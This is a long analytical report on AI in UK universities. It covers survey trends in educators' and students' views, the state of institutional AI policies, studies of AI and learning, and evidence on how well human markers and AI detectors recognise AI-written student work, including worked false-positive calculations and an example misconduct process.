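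HEPI describes an international study in which medical students diagnosed virtual patients using the cases alone, with lecturers' feedback, with AI support, or with AI support and feedback from both the AI tool and lecturers. The last group performed best. Students who had AI support without feedback scored lowest, even below those who had only the cases, but were the most confident.

HEPI gives neither the scores nor the number of students, so readers can't judge how large or reliable the differences were. If the finding is right, it is a particular problem for surveys like Coursera's, which relied on students to judge whether AI had helped them. The medical students whom AI had helped least would probably have given the most enthusiastic answers.

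### What separates helpful use from harmful use

A simple explanation for these results would be that AI tutors help students learn, while ordinary chatbots harm their learning. This fits the high-school maths experiment and the Chilean one. Most instructors in the trial by Li and colleagues also required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer.

In the two short university experiments, however, ordinary or unrestricted AI improved students' results on tests taken without AI. Fischer and colleagues found that students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to read first, a statistically significant difference. Students can therefore learn from AI that can give them the answer, and in that experiment the restriction made the tutor less useful.

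One likely reason is that they were learning different things. Someone new to a topic needs facts and explanations, and a chatbot can supply both quickly. The high-school pupils needed to learn to solve maths problems, and every solution they took from the chatbot meant one less chance to practise. Contractor and Reyes's mixed result supports this, since students' knowledge improved but their analytical writing hardly did. AI may therefore help a UK student understand more about the gold standard without making them any better at writing history essays.

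Learning also depends on what students do with the time AI saves. In a supervised session they have little to gain by finishing early, so they can spend that time on understanding the material. At home, a student who drafts an essay in one hour instead of ten may go to work or to bed. That is a reasonable decision, but much of the learning would have happened in those nine hours. The students in Germany, who had a paid exam ahead of them, kept reading even when they had an AI tutor. In Maryland, students with access to the assistant took part less in the course, although so few opened the assistant that the link is uncertain.

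A later test without AI gives students a reason to use AI to understand the material, as the biomedical student who argued with it before exams told Wonkhe. Such a test is also the only way for a lecturer to see whether students used it that way. Feedback seems to matter because it shows students their mistakes while they can still correct them. A chatbot can provide feedback, but in Maryland hardly anyone asked for it.

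All the results except Maryland's large fall in grades can be true together if AI helps some students and harms others. It would help those who still do the thinking the course is meant to teach, spend the time they save on learning and find out where they are wrong. It would harm those who let it do that thinking for them and whose ability is first tested in an exam. It should make almost no difference where students rarely use it, as in Tennessee.

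UK students' use of AI covers this whole range. The 80% who told Coursera that their grades had improved could include both students who practise with AI before an exam and students who have it draft coursework that no later test checks, and both groups could be telling the truth.

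## How educators' views and confidence changed

UK educators were 18 points more positive about AI than their students in an October 2024 survey, but 16 points less positive than students in a second survey a year later. The gap mostly changed direction, although Coursera titled its December 2025 release "Higher education divide widens".

The table shows UK educators' answers in both years, taken from the releases that FE News published.

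| UK educators who | October 2024 | October 2025 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Think AI has a positive impact on higher education | 85% | 69% | −16 |
| Think AI has improved the quality of higher education | 72% | 58% | −14 |
| See no actual or possible negative impact | 21% | 3% | −18 |
| Think educators have the right skills to use AI | 37% | 27% | −10 |
| Say their university has a policy on AI | 48% | 30% | −18 |
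| Think higher education is unprepared for AI | 62% | 46% | −16 |
| Think unregulated AI will undermine degrees | 74% | 55% | −19 |
| Use AI often or always in their work | 69% | 68% | −1 |
| Use AI always | 21% | 33% | +12 |

### Less praise and less alarm

Coursera has not said how many UK educators answered in 2025, but its results allow an estimate. Educators and students together were 77% positive, halfway between the educators' 69% and the students' 85%, so the two groups were probably about equal in size. If the UK supplied a fifth of the 4,261 respondents, about 425 UK educators responded, compared with 501 in the first survey. With random samples of that size, chance would rarely move a percentage by more than six or seven points, and every fall in opinion in the table is larger.

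Fewer educators praised AI, but fewer also thought that higher education was unprepared for it or that it would undermine degrees if unregulated. This suggests that educators did not simply turn against AI, because that should have made them more worried about degrees.

Perhaps AI had become ordinary. A lecturer who expected it in 2024 to transform teaching or make degrees worthless might have expected neither by 2025. She could also have seen enough poor AI-written essays to stop believing that AI did no harm.

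Another possible explanation is that the educators in the second panel were less inclined to agree with any statement. Agreement with six statements in the table fell by 10 to 19 points, whether the statement was positive or negative about AI. A new "don't know" option could have had the same effect, but students would presumably have had it too, and their agreement that AI had improved higher education rose by 24 points. A different mix of educators is therefore the more likely of these two explanations, and it could account for part of every fall.

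The share of educators who saw no possible harm fell from 21% to 3%, but the drop may mean little. Coursera reports worries such as cheating and privacy as options that respondents chose, so the figures probably come from a "none" option on a list. A longer list of harms would lead fewer people to choose "none". The 21% recorded in 2024 was also strange, because only 3% of students saw no possible harm that year.

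The question about skills may also have changed. In 2024, according to FE News, Coursera wrote that 37% of educators thought their peers had the right skills to use AI to their advantage. In 2025 it wrote that 27% thought "they and their colleagues" had them. If the questionnaire changed in the same way, it became harder to say yes, because an educator who trusted her colleagues' skills but not her own could have agreed only in 2024. The 2025 UK figure is close to the 25% Coursera found across the five countries for educators who thought they and their peers had the right skills.

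Training in AI does not guarantee that students see their lecturers as capable. SDF's *‘Seeing is believing’ when it comes to AI usage*, a blog post for university staff developers, notes that in the Digital Education Council's 2026 survey, 64% of teaching staff had received some training in AI literacy, but only 29% of students believed their instructors were well equipped to guide them. A short course on writing prompts would count as training, but it would not teach a history lecturer which uses of AI are sensible in a history essay.

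In its February release, published by FE News as *AI use by UK students doubles year-on-year, as educator confidence slips*, Coursera wrote that fewer UK educators felt prepared, but also that they felt "less unprepared" than those in any other country. The first claim relies on questions about educators' own skills and their ability to recognise AI-written work, in which confidence had also fallen. The second relies on a question about the whole higher education system, which lecturers may well think is coping better than they are, and it also counts students' answers.

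### The same 30% as a decline and as a lead

Coursera has presented the 30% of UK educators who reported an AI policy in two ways. In December it compared the figure with the previous year's 48% and wrote of "falling awareness and confidence in institutional governance". In February it left out the 48%, compared the 30% with a five-country average of 26% and a US figure of 20%, and put the comparison under a heading about the progress of UK universities.

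Neither comparison supports the conclusion Coursera drew from it. Educators reported whether a policy existed, so their answers measure awareness rather than confidence in the policy or in the university's leaders. The UK's lead over four other countries in one year doesn't show that the UK improved, and the only earlier UK figure was higher.

The UK's lead is also small. If the overall figure of 26% gives each country equal weight, the five national figures add up to 130. Subtracting 30 for the UK and 20 for the United States leaves 80 for India, Mexico and Saudi Arabia, an average of about 27. At least one of them must therefore be within about three points of the UK, or five allowing for rounding, and a gap of that size could be due to chance. The UK's ten-point lead over the United States is less likely to be due to chance.

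Coursera's February release also reported a share of educators as a share of institutions, saying that "just 30% of UK universities" have a formal policy. The full report gives the figure as 30% of universities in the UK summary and as 30% of educators on the next page. Coursera's download page for the report makes the same mistake with the figure for all five countries, "26% of institutions". The US version reported by eCampus News (2026) correctly gives the American figure as 20% of educators, but it also quotes Baker Stein on the "small share of U.S. universities" with a policy.

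The share of lecturers who know of a policy can be very different from the share of universities that have one. If every university in the country had a policy but only three in ten lecturers knew about it, Coursera's survey would give 30% rather than 100%. A survey of individuals also counts a large university many times and may miss a small one.

Coursera has not published the exact question it asked about AI policies in either year. The 2024 release describes "a policy in place to manage" AI, the December 2025 release "a policy in place regarding AI usage", and the full report "a formal policy governing AI use". These may be three descriptions of one question. But if only the second questionnaire contained the word "formal", some educators whose university had only guidance, a web page or a set of principles would have said yes in 2024 and no in 2025.

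A survey by the University and College Union (UCU), which represents academic staff, suggests that Coursera's earlier figure of 48% was reasonable. UCU questioned its members in the summer and early autumn of 2024, just before Coursera's first survey. Most respondents said that their institution had a policy on generative AI, and almost 70% of those policies let students use it if they reported doing so. Members who answer a union survey about AI probably know more about it than their colleagues, so one would expect a result somewhat higher than Coursera's. The true figure could have fallen to 30% a year later only if many universities had withdrawn their policies or many staff had forgotten them.

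### What universities have published

The best check on the 30% is a count of the policies themselves. In *What UK university AI policies actually do*, Illingworth (2026) tested whether a student, parent or regulator could find a university's policy through a search engine without logging in. On 16 February 2026, four months after Coursera's survey, he looked for policies from 163 UK institutions with degree-awarding powers. An AI coding agent wrote the programs that collected the text.

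He found public policies at 96 institutions, or 59%. The web addresses he had identified for 39 others led to no AI policy, in some cases because the university had moved or removed the page. He found nothing public at the remaining 28. Some of these 67 institutions may keep their rules on an intranet, so at least 59% have a policy. The share with a public policy was 75% in the Russell Group, 69% at universities founded since 1992, 68% at other older universities and 18% at specialist institutions such as conservatoires.

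If Coursera's educators had been spread evenly across these institutions, 59% would have worked somewhere with a public policy, but only 30% said that their university had one. Even if that 30% all worked at the 96 institutions with a public policy, about half of the educators there did not report it. The real share at those institutions was probably higher, because the specialist institutions that rarely publish a policy tend to employ few lecturers. Any policies published between October and February would lower that share, but it seems unlikely that enough appeared in those four months to close the gap.

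National guidance has been available for longer. In 2023, the Russell Group published principles on generative AI in education, including commitments to help students and staff become AI-literate and to adapt teaching and assessment. Several universities refer to these principles in their own policies, but Illingworth regards them as high-level commitments rather than operational guidance. He found no sector-wide model policy, agreed minimum standard or scale of permitted use, even though bodies such as Universities UK and Jisc exist partly to coordinate such work.

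The number of published policies does not show whether they are useful. Illingworth first counted words associated with education and with detection, which put 86% of the policies on the education side. He then read 19 of them closely and judged only five to be genuinely educational, while eight were mainly about detecting misuse. Loughborough University's guidance, for example, uses the language of good scholarship but tells students to save AI outputs, write an acknowledgement, describe their use and reference it. Illingworth considers this an audit trail for misconduct investigations, but it could also be ordinary good practice, like keeping notes on sources. He coded the policies alone, and his classification depends more on such judgements than his count of policies does.

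### How rules can miss the lecturer

Where a university keeps its AI rules affects whether a lecturer would call them a policy. Illingworth found documents ranging from detailed guides to single paragraphs added to a misconduct procedure. A lecturer at a university with only such a paragraph might truthfully say that it had no formal AI policy, even though a student who submitted an AI-written essay there could be penalised. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026) draws on the misconduct procedures of all 140 universities it counts in the UK, and describes a growing reliance on students' declarations, oral examinations and admissions.

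Staff can also miss a policy because nobody has told them about it. Coursera's educators included seminar leaders, some of whom are postgraduates or hourly-paid staff who teach a few classes a week and do not attend the meetings where departments discuss policies. US universities have the same problem. EDUCAUSE's survey *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education* ran in September and October 2025 and received 1,960 responses. AIR (2026), a partner in the research, highlights a lack of awareness of AI policies among staff and reports that 56% had done work with AI tools that their institution did not provide.

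Many rules also leave the important decision to the person who runs the module. The University of Stirling has a five-level scale that goes from prohibiting AI in an assessment to using it creatively. Such a scale gives staff and students common terms, but someone still has to choose a level for each essay. *AI Governance · Higher Education · 30 Universities · 10 Countries · 2026* (sanand0, 2026), an online comparison of policies from 26 universities around the world, found that all of them let individual courses set stricter rules.

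Suppose a university lets students use AI only as their module leader permits. One economics lecturer allows it for checking code and says so in the module handbook. Another has not thought about it, and her handbook still has last year's paragraph on plagiarism. Both work under the same policy, but only the first is likely to say that the university has one. The second lecturer's students have to guess what is allowed, which helps explain why the Office for Students' *Making AI work for students* (2026) found that students are often unclear about the rules even where policies exist.

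Michal Bobula, who teaches accounting and finance at the University of the West of England, thinks that universities are planning for AI at the wrong level. In *AI strategy has the wrong address*, Bobula (2026) says that most universities now have an AI strategy or are writing one, but that these consist of principles and general guidance that do not reach individual modules. He proposes that each module leader pick the one use of AI they could best defend in their subject, try it with students for a year, and revise it. For example, accounting students might check figures that AI had extracted against the original documents and learn how often it gets them wrong. He would also accept a module leader's decision that AI has no useful place in the module.

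Bobula's plan would give lecturers a reason to know the rules, because they would write some of them. It would also cost money. He wants the work counted in staff workloads and suggests that each department have an AI lead who knows which tools the university has licensed and what other modules are doing. Without this kind of coordination, a student could face six unrelated experiments in one year.

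### AI tools and encouragement from universities

While the educators Coursera surveyed became less likely to report a policy, students became more likely to say that their universities provided AI tools and encouraged their use. The share of undergraduates who said that their institution provided AI tools rose from 9% in HEPI's first survey to 23% in its second and 38% in its third, in December 2025. The share who felt that it encouraged them to use AI rose from 28% to 37% between the second and third surveys. The share who said that a ban or discouragement from their institution made them less likely to use AI fell from 31% to 21%.

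HEPI describes the first of these trends as an increase in the number of institutions providing tools, but the 38% is a share of students. Coursera made the same mistake. Some students may not know what their university offers, and others may count tools that it did not set out to offer. When asked which tools they had, students most often named ChatGPT, followed by Microsoft Copilot. HEPI could not tell whether those who named ChatGPT had a paid version or just permission to use the free one. Many universities already have a Microsoft Office subscription that includes basic access to Copilot.

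The share of students encouraged to use AI grew fastest in the Russell Group, from 26% to 39%. At other universities founded before 1992, it was 30%. While 68% of students considered AI skills essential, 48% said their teaching staff were helping them develop these skills for their careers. Among arts and humanities students, 26% said this.

HEPI's findings make it less likely that universities as a whole stepped back from governing AI in 2025. A university that buys a licence usually has to decide who may use the product and with what data. But when an IT department agrees a licence, a lecturer may see only a new button in her email program, with no explanation of whether her students may use it for their essays.

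### How educators use AI themselves

In its February release, Coursera cited the 68% of UK educators who used AI often or always as evidence of increasing adoption, but the figure had been 69% a year earlier. The share of all educators using AI "always" rose from 21% to 33%, while the share using it "often" fell from 48% to 35%. If the same kinds of people answered both surveys, roughly one educator in eight moved from "often" to "always".

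Educators who answered "always" may mean that they use AI every working day or always have a chatbot open, since nobody uses AI for every part of a lecturer's job. Some could also be using it more often without having chosen to, because it is built into office software.

Marking and grading exams was UK educators' third most common use of AI, at 34%, after drafting correspondence and planning teaching. Across the five countries, an average of 30% used AI to mark exams, and 30% used it to mark other student work. Coursera has not published the UK share for 2024. Marking was outside the top three uses that year, and the third was at 45%, so the use of AI for marking may have risen or fallen since.

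Coursera's 34% figure for marking covers several uses of AI. A lecturer might read an exam script, decide on a mark of 62 and have AI turn her notes into a clear paragraph. She might ask it to check that she has applied the criteria consistently across 80 scripts, or she might upload the scripts and accept the marks it suggests. She makes the academic judgement in the first two cases, so the 34% cannot be read as the share of educators who let AI decide grades.

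Among educators, 34% used AI to mark exams and 27% thought that they and their colleagues had the right skills to use it. So at least 7% of educators marked exams with AI without that confidence, and the share would be about 25% if confidence made no difference to who used AI for marking.

Other UK surveys found lower rates of AI use. According to Times Higher Education's *One in four UK lecturers ‘now using AI tools in teaching’* (2024), Jisc surveyed 3,287 teaching staff at 33 institutions and found that 24% used AI in their teaching. In UCU's survey, more than 40% were using, or working on using, large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) in their teaching. Coursera's question was broader because "work" includes emails and administration. Both other surveys also took place at least a year before Coursera's second one. But Coursera's 2024 figure was already 69%, and the difference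 in wording probably does not explain all of the gap with Jisc's 24%. Another reason may be that people who sign up to answer online surveys are more comfortable with technology than the average lecturer.

Jisc (2025) surveyed leaders in further and higher education and found that AI adoption was rising, particularly in teaching and learning, while preparedness lagged in key areas. The leaders saw a persistent need for staff development.

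### Why opinion fell while use did not

Educators' opinion of AI can fall while their use of it holds steady, without anyone acting against their own views. In 2025, 31% of UK educators did not consider AI's effect positive, and 32% did not use AI often or always. These could be almost all the same people. Coursera could check this by publishing the opinions of heavy and light users separately, which would also show whether heavier users view AI more or less favourably.

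Coursera asked about AI's effect on higher education, so even a lecturer who used AI heavily and valued it in her own work could have given a negative answer. AI can save her time on routine emails while depriving her students of the practice that an essay was meant to provide.

American evidence fits this explanation. In a survey of more than a thousand faculty members by Elon University and AAC&U (2026), a US association of colleges and universities, more than three-quarters expected AI to increase concerns about academic integrity. Two-thirds thought it would diminish students' critical thinking, and many feared that students would rely on it too much. These worries are all about students, so AI's usefulness to staff does not relieve them.

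In a survey at a single UK institution, reported in Song's *Still emerging* (2026), students were more positive than staff about the likely gains from AI. Staff expertise varied so much that many would have struggled to recognise educationally appropriate uses or to tell whether their students were making them. The main use that emerged consistently among students was improving language and producing text. A lecturer who mostly encounters AI through such text sees little of its use for revision or explanation, which students may value most.

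Lack of support is another plausible cause. Over about a year, a Jisc adviser spoke to 462 teaching staff for Jisc's *Staff perceptions of AI 2025* (2025) and concluded that they were not adapting "from a level playing field". In Jisc's *2024/5 UK higher education teaching staff digital experience insights survey findings*, staff asked for clearer guidance, better training and dedicated time for professional development. McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI*, describes education leaders trying to produce an AI strategy with no roadmap, little money, and considerable ambivalence or resistance among colleagues. Lecturers in those conditions can keep using chatbots themselves and still become less confident that their universities are using AI well.

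Better AI may also have lowered educators' confidence in their skills. Baker Stein argued in February that educators found it harder to keep up as the models became more sophisticated. In October 2024, a lecturer might have thought it was enough to know how to write a good prompt. A year later, she might also have felt that she needed to redesign an assignment that the new models could complete. Her skills could have improved but still fallen further behind what she thought the job required.

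Fear of losing their jobs to AI seems a weaker explanation. The UK sector has cut tens of thousands of posts, and respondents to a Times Higher Education redundancy survey were widely concerned about the effects. Yet the magazine's *AI risk to university jobs despite staff believing roles are safe* (2026) reports that they generally did not expect AI to take their own jobs in the short term. Experts warned in the same article that universities might still use automation to justify cuts. The cuts could also affect attitudes indirectly, because staff who have taken over a former colleague's marking may use AI to get through it and resent having to.

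Enthusiasm for AI is not falling everywhere. KU Center for Teaching Excellence's *Worldwide, faculty express optimism about AI; in the U.S., not so much* contrasts the Digital Education Council's results for the United States and Canada with those elsewhere. In those two countries, fewer faculty were engaging with generative AI than before, opinion of it had also declined, and faculty were far more pessimistic than their colleagues elsewhere. This is hard to reconcile with Coursera's finding that 75% of American educators used AI often or always, the highest share in the five countries. Coursera did not survey the US in 2024, so it cannot show whether use fell there, but the contrast is another reason to suspect that its panels contain unusually many keen users.

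None of these surveys asked UK staff the same questions in both autumns, so none can confirm the 16-point fall in opinion. They do make the 2025 level believable, since many educators elsewhere use AI regularly but have serious worries about students. The size of the fall is more doubtful, because a second panel less inclined to agree with survey statements would have exaggerated it.

### Students' objections to AI in teaching and marking

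Students also have complaints about how universities use AI, although Coursera's and HEPI's reports give no figure for how many object to AI marking. Jisc held in-depth discussions with more than 170 students and learners in colleges and universities for its 2025 report on student perceptions. They wanted clearer guidance, fairer access to tools and a greater say in how their institutions introduce AI. Most already considered AI an essential part of their studies and were not asking universities to keep it out.

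Staff and students can appear to follow different rules, which is one source of resentment. In Coursera's 2024 survey, 53% of educators thought that using AI to help with university work should count as cheating, while 69% used AI often or always in their own work. The two positions are compatible, because a lecturer isn't being assessed on her seminar plans. But a student who has signed a declaration about her use of AI may find that distinction less persuasive when her feedback seems to have been written by a chatbot.

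Illingworth similarly objects that universities do not have to be as open about how they detect AI use as students are expected to be about how they use it. The University of Liverpool warns in its guidance that a student who refuses to declare how they used AI may be trying to hide that the work is not their own. The Office for Students now advises universities to tell students where and how staff have used AI in teaching materials, and to assure the quality of AI-supported feedback.

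Other students object to having to use AI at all. Twenty-three per cent told HEPI that its environmental impact made them less likely to use it. A Durham University policy for its partnership with theological colleges tells teachers not to demand that students use AI tools or make heavy use unavoidable, and treats refusal as a legitimate ethical choice. This protects students who do not want to put their essays into a chatbot, but a lecturer who uses AI for marking may still do so.

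## Whether AI-written work can be recognised

In October 2025, 26% of UK educators told Coursera they were confident they could detect AI-written work, down from 42% a year earlier. FE News reported a US figure of 22%, and eCampus News reported 27% for the five countries together. UK educators are therefore about as confident as the average, and the four-point gap with US educators could be due to chance.

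Coursera asked educators how confident they were that they could recognise AI-written work, but did not test them on any essays. In 2024, according to FE News, 38% of educators said they had received more AI-written assignments in the previous six months. The accuracy of those answers also depends on how well educators can recognise such work. If they had been overrating that ability, their loss of confidence made their view of it more accurate. Other researchers have tested the ability by giving lecturers and examiners texts of known origin.

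### Tests of human markers

The best-known test took place at the University of Reading in summer 2023, when Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues used 33 fake student accounts to submit 63 exam scripts written by GPT-4 for five undergraduate psychology modules (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024). Students sat these exams at home, writing either four short answers in two and a half hours or one essay in eight hours. The markers did not know about the trial, but they had guidance on warning signs, such as answers that seemed too good to be true and references that did not support the claims.

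Markers flagged four of the 63 AI scripts (6%), and mentioned AI in only two of those cases. They flagged none of the 17 essays. With so few scripts, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 15%. On average, the AI scripts scored just over five marks higher than the real students' work, although they did worse in the only final-year module, which had three AI scripts. The trial could not measure how often markers suspect honest students, because some of the 1,134 real scripts may also have contained AI text.

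Reading's markers had no particular reason to doubt any of the scripts they graded. In most later experiments, participants knew that some of the texts came from AI, which should have made detection easier. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that people mostly did little better than chance. In the studies of essays, personal statements and academic manuscripts, average accuracy was 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

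In one of these studies, 63 university lecturers judged excerpts resembling German theses. They recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones. In another, 60 trainee teachers sorted essays written in the style of 17-year-olds and got 49.9% right. Some raters did much better, including two who judged applications to a physical therapy course and were right 97% and 99% of the time. But results from two people reading one familiar kind of text are weak evidence about lecturers in general.

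AI-written work is hard to recognise. *Can educators distinguish between medical student and generative AI‐authored reflections?* (Wraith, Carnegy and colleagues, 2025) reports a test at Imperial College London in which 28 clinical teachers each read four short reflections and thought aloud while deciding whether a student or AI had written each one. They got 2.7 out of four right on average, where guessing would have got two. Depending on the topic, they recognised between 36% and 64% of the AI reflections and between 64% and 86% of the students' own.

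Many of the teachers took spelling mistakes as a sign of a student and perfect grammar as a sign of AI. They disagreed about long sentences, which some attributed to students and others to AI. Several wondered whether a very good reflection came from AI or from an excellent student. Markers who treat polished writing as a sign of AI will therefore suspect some of the best writers in the class.

People did slightly better in other recent studies. In *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, a 2025 experiment, medical and humanities experts identified the AI text about 70% of the time. They compared two texts by different authors, which is easier than judging one essay alone. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), university admissions officers gave 460 ratings to a set of 50 human and 50 AI essays. Most could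 tell the two kinds apart, but not reliably.

Practice seems to help people recognise AI-written text. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes teachers of English as a second language who improved from 61% to 67% after briefly seeing examples. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), researchers hired people to label articles as human- or AI-written. Those who rarely or never used AI did poorly but were highly confident, while five people who often used it for writing did very well.

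On average, UK educators' lower confidence is closer to the truth. Few of the tests suggest that 42% of lecturers can reliably recognise AI-written work, and even 26% may be too high. But the fall does not show that individual educators became better judges of their own ability. The 26% could be mostly heavy AI users who have learned what AI writing looks like, or mostly people who have hardly used AI. Coursera could publish educators' confidence by level of AI use, because it asked how often they used it.

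### How AI detectors work

An AI detector estimates how closely a text resembles AI writing. *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms* (Cheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes two features that many detectors measure. The first is how predictable the wording is, because language models tend to choose common patterns of words. The second is how much the sentences vary in length and structure, because human writing usually varies more than AI writing. Some detectors also compare a text with large collections of human and AI writing, or look for hidden markers that an AI tool has inserted.

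The usual measure of predictability is perplexity. A language model gives each word in the text a probability based on the words before it. For a text of N words, perplexity is exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of word i. If every word had a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20, the same as for a choice among 20 equally likely words. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, which a detector rates as more likely to come from AI.

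People also write predictable prose, especially in lab reports and summaries of standard theories. This is one cause of false positives, in which a detector flags human work as AI-written.

Early claims for AI detectors did not hold up well. Scarfe and colleagues recount that OpenAI withdrew its detector after it recognised only 26% of AI text. Turnitin first advertised 97% detection with fewer than one false positive in 100, then acknowledged that results in real use differed from its laboratory results. Cheng and colleagues cite two later comparisons of many detectors. In one, false positive rates ranged from 10% to 14%. In the other, they ranged from zero to 50%, and the tools missed between 8% and 100% of AI texts.

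These rates differ so much between products that a university needs to know how its detector performs on its own students' work. A rate measured on complete texts written by one AI model may not apply to another model, a shorter assignment or an essay that a student has edited.

### Why mixed text is hard to classify

Most experiments compare wholly human text with wholly AI text, but students often combine the two. Cheng and colleagues took the introductions of 30 healthcare articles published before ChatGPT and used GPT-4o to make four more versions of each. Three free detectors then scored every version. The table shows the average percentage of AI text that each detector reported.

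| Version of the introduction | ZeroGPT | Phrasly | Grammarly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human original | 6.5% | 5.9% | 1.6% |
| AI checked spelling and punctuation | 20.2% | 24.8% | 3.0% |
| AI also edited grammar, structure and readability | 43.1% | 45.1% | 11.5% |
| AI wrote it from the original's main points | 89.9% | 85.6% | 62.5% |
| AI wrote it from the title alone | 92.5% | 92.4% | 50.0% |

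The tools' scores mostly rise with the amount of AI involvement, but a student whose lecturer allows AI for proofreading could get 25% from one tool and 3% from another. Five experienced researchers and educators did much worse than the software. When Cheng and colleagues asked them to sort introductions into the five categories, they got 19% right, while guessing would have given 20%.

A middling score is also hard to interpret. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of detection, asks whether such a percentage is the probability that AI generated the essay or that the student used AI at some point. Readers may also take it as the share of sentences that AI wrote. Misconduct rules usually depend on how a student produced the work, but the same text may have been produced in several ways. A paragraph could be the student's own writing after an AI grammar check or AI writing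 that the student rearranged, and the rules may allow only one of these.

### What a flag means among 1,000 essays

If students submit 1,000 essays, 120 of which contain AI text, a detector that catches 80% of those 120 will correctly flag 96 and miss 24. With a false positive rate of 1%, it will also wrongly flag about nine of the 880 essays without AI text. With a rate of 5%, it will wrongly flag 44.

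These figures are illustrative. The 120 essays are based on the 12% of students who told HEPI they had put AI text directly into assessed work. Nobody knows what share of essays contain AI text, so the table also shows the results if only 30 do.

| Essays containing AI text | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 120 | 1% | 96 | 9 | 8% |
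| 120 | 5% | 96 | 44 | 31% |
| 30 | 1% | 24 | 10 | 29% |
| 30 | 5% | 24 | 49 | 67% |

If a detector has a false positive rate of 5%, nearly a third of its flags are wrong when 120 essays contain AI text, and about two-thirds are wrong when only 30 do. The share rises because there are fewer essays to flag correctly and more human-written ones to flag by mistake.

Lecturers who had to make the same decision might do worse. The 63 lecturers in the German thesis study recognised 57% of AI texts and wrongly suspected 36% of human ones. At those rates, they would correctly flag about 68 of the 120 AI-written essays and wrongly flag about 317 of the 880 human-written ones, so 82% of their flags would be wrong. In practice, markers avoid most false flags by reporting only strong suspicions, but the Reading trial suggests that they then miss nearly all the AI work.

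The risk also builds up over a degree. A student who submits 24 essays without using AI has about a 20% chance of at least one wrong flag if the rate is 1%, and about a 70% chance if it is 5%. This assumes that each essay carries the same independent risk. If some students' normal style resembles AI writing, they will get more of the wrong flags and others will get fewer.

### Who gets wrongly flagged

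The clearest evidence of such a pattern concerns people writing in a second language. *Who Wrote This?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English-language test. The detectors unanimously labelled 18 of the essays as AI-written, and 89 were flagged by at least one detector.

The detectors in that experiment are now old, so its results may not apply to current products. The result is still a reason not to try one detector after another until one flags an essay. If seven detectors each had a false positive rate of 5% and made their mistakes independently, about 30% of human-written essays would get at least one false flag.

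In the Edinburgh Napier survey, international students were the group most likely to rely on AI, so even a perfect detector would flag them more often. A higher flag rate would therefore not by itself prove that a detector is unfair to them. To test for bias, a university would need to compare false positive rates between international and other students on work it knows they wrote without AI, such as essays from supervised exams.

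Many students worry about a false accusation. In HEPI's latest survey, 42% said the risk of their university accusing them of cheating made them less likely to use AI. This was the most common deterrent, though it had fallen from 53% a year earlier. Some students who use AI within the rules, or don't use it, may share this fear. One told HEPI of a "constant worry" that a detector would flag their work, although they had never used AI to write an assignment. Another avoided certain words, and a third thought people with good literacy skills often faced accusations.

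These comments show that detection can influence how honest students write, and a student who chooses a less precise word to avoid suspicion makes her essay worse. The comments do not measure how often false accusations happen.

### Whether to keep using detectors

Some universities do not use AI detectors. Durham University has no software for identifying AI text, and its investigations start when a member of staff flags an assignment, according to *No AI-related misconduct referrals since 2023/24* (Davey, 2026) in the student newspaper Palatinate. Newcastle and Westminster have joined Southampton in deciding not to renew their Turnitin contracts, Times Higher Education reported in October (*More universities end Turnitin contracts as concerns mount*, 2026). Turnitin checks for copied text as well as AI writing, so those decisions were not only about AI detection.

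The strategy director of the Office for Students, England's university regulator, said AI detectors were not reliable enough for disciplinary use, according to 凤凰网's *英格兰高校监管机构警告AI作弊，要求大学增加纸笔考试与口头答辩* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report.

Detectors may be worth keeping as one signal because, without them, staff have only their own suspicions, which are often worse. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the software could distinguish levels of AI use that people could not, and two of the three tools agreed closely. A high score might reasonably lead a lecturer to ask a student about her sources, as an odd change of style would. Cheng and colleagues cautiously support using the tools in this way, but not relying on them alone.

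Detectors are also better suited to measuring groups than to judging individuals. If a university knows that its detector catches 80% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of others, it can correct for those errors. In the example above, the detector flagged 14% of essays, so the estimated share containing AI text is (0.14 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 12%. A department could use that estimate to identify a problem with an assignment without accusing anyone.

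If a lecturer sees an AI detector's score before judging a paper, her opinion is not independent evidence. *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, a study from July 2026, starts from the concern that a single percentage can change how a teacher reads a paper. After seeing "80% AI", a lecturer may become suspicious of a smooth paragraph she would otherwise have praised. She could reduce this risk by writing down her own concerns before opening the report.

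### A suspected case from flag to appeal

Suppose a marker suspects the history student's essay on the gold standard because two of its references do not exist. The marker refers it to the department's academic misconduct officer, who decides whether there is enough evidence to investigate. Details vary between universities, but the student should then receive the allegation and the evidence, with time to reply.

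She can usually respond at a meeting, often with support from the students' union. Staff may ask how she found her sources or why she blamed the budget crisis rather than the run on the pound. She can show notes, drafts and the document's version history. The invented references are stronger evidence than a detector score because anyone can check them, and submitting them may break the rules even if she wrote the essay herself. A hesitant answer is weaker evidence, since a student who wrote every word may still explain it badly when her degree is at stake.

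The university has to prove its case, normally on the balance of probabilities, meaning that misconduct is more likely than not. The example of 1,000 essays shows why a flag alone is not enough. If 120 essays contain AI text and the false positive rate is 1%, a flagged essay has a 92% chance of containing AI text. If only 30 do and the rate is 5%, the chance falls to 33%. A panel rarely knows which figures apply to its case. Even where the chance is 69%, as in the table's second row, a panel that treated every flag as proof would wrongly find against nearly one flagged student in three. The panel also has to decide whether the AI text broke the rules for that assignment.

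If the panel finds against the student, the penalty could be a warning, a capped mark, a zero or, in the most serious cases, expulsion. In 2023/24, Durham expelled at least two students in cases involving collusion and AI use, according to Davey.

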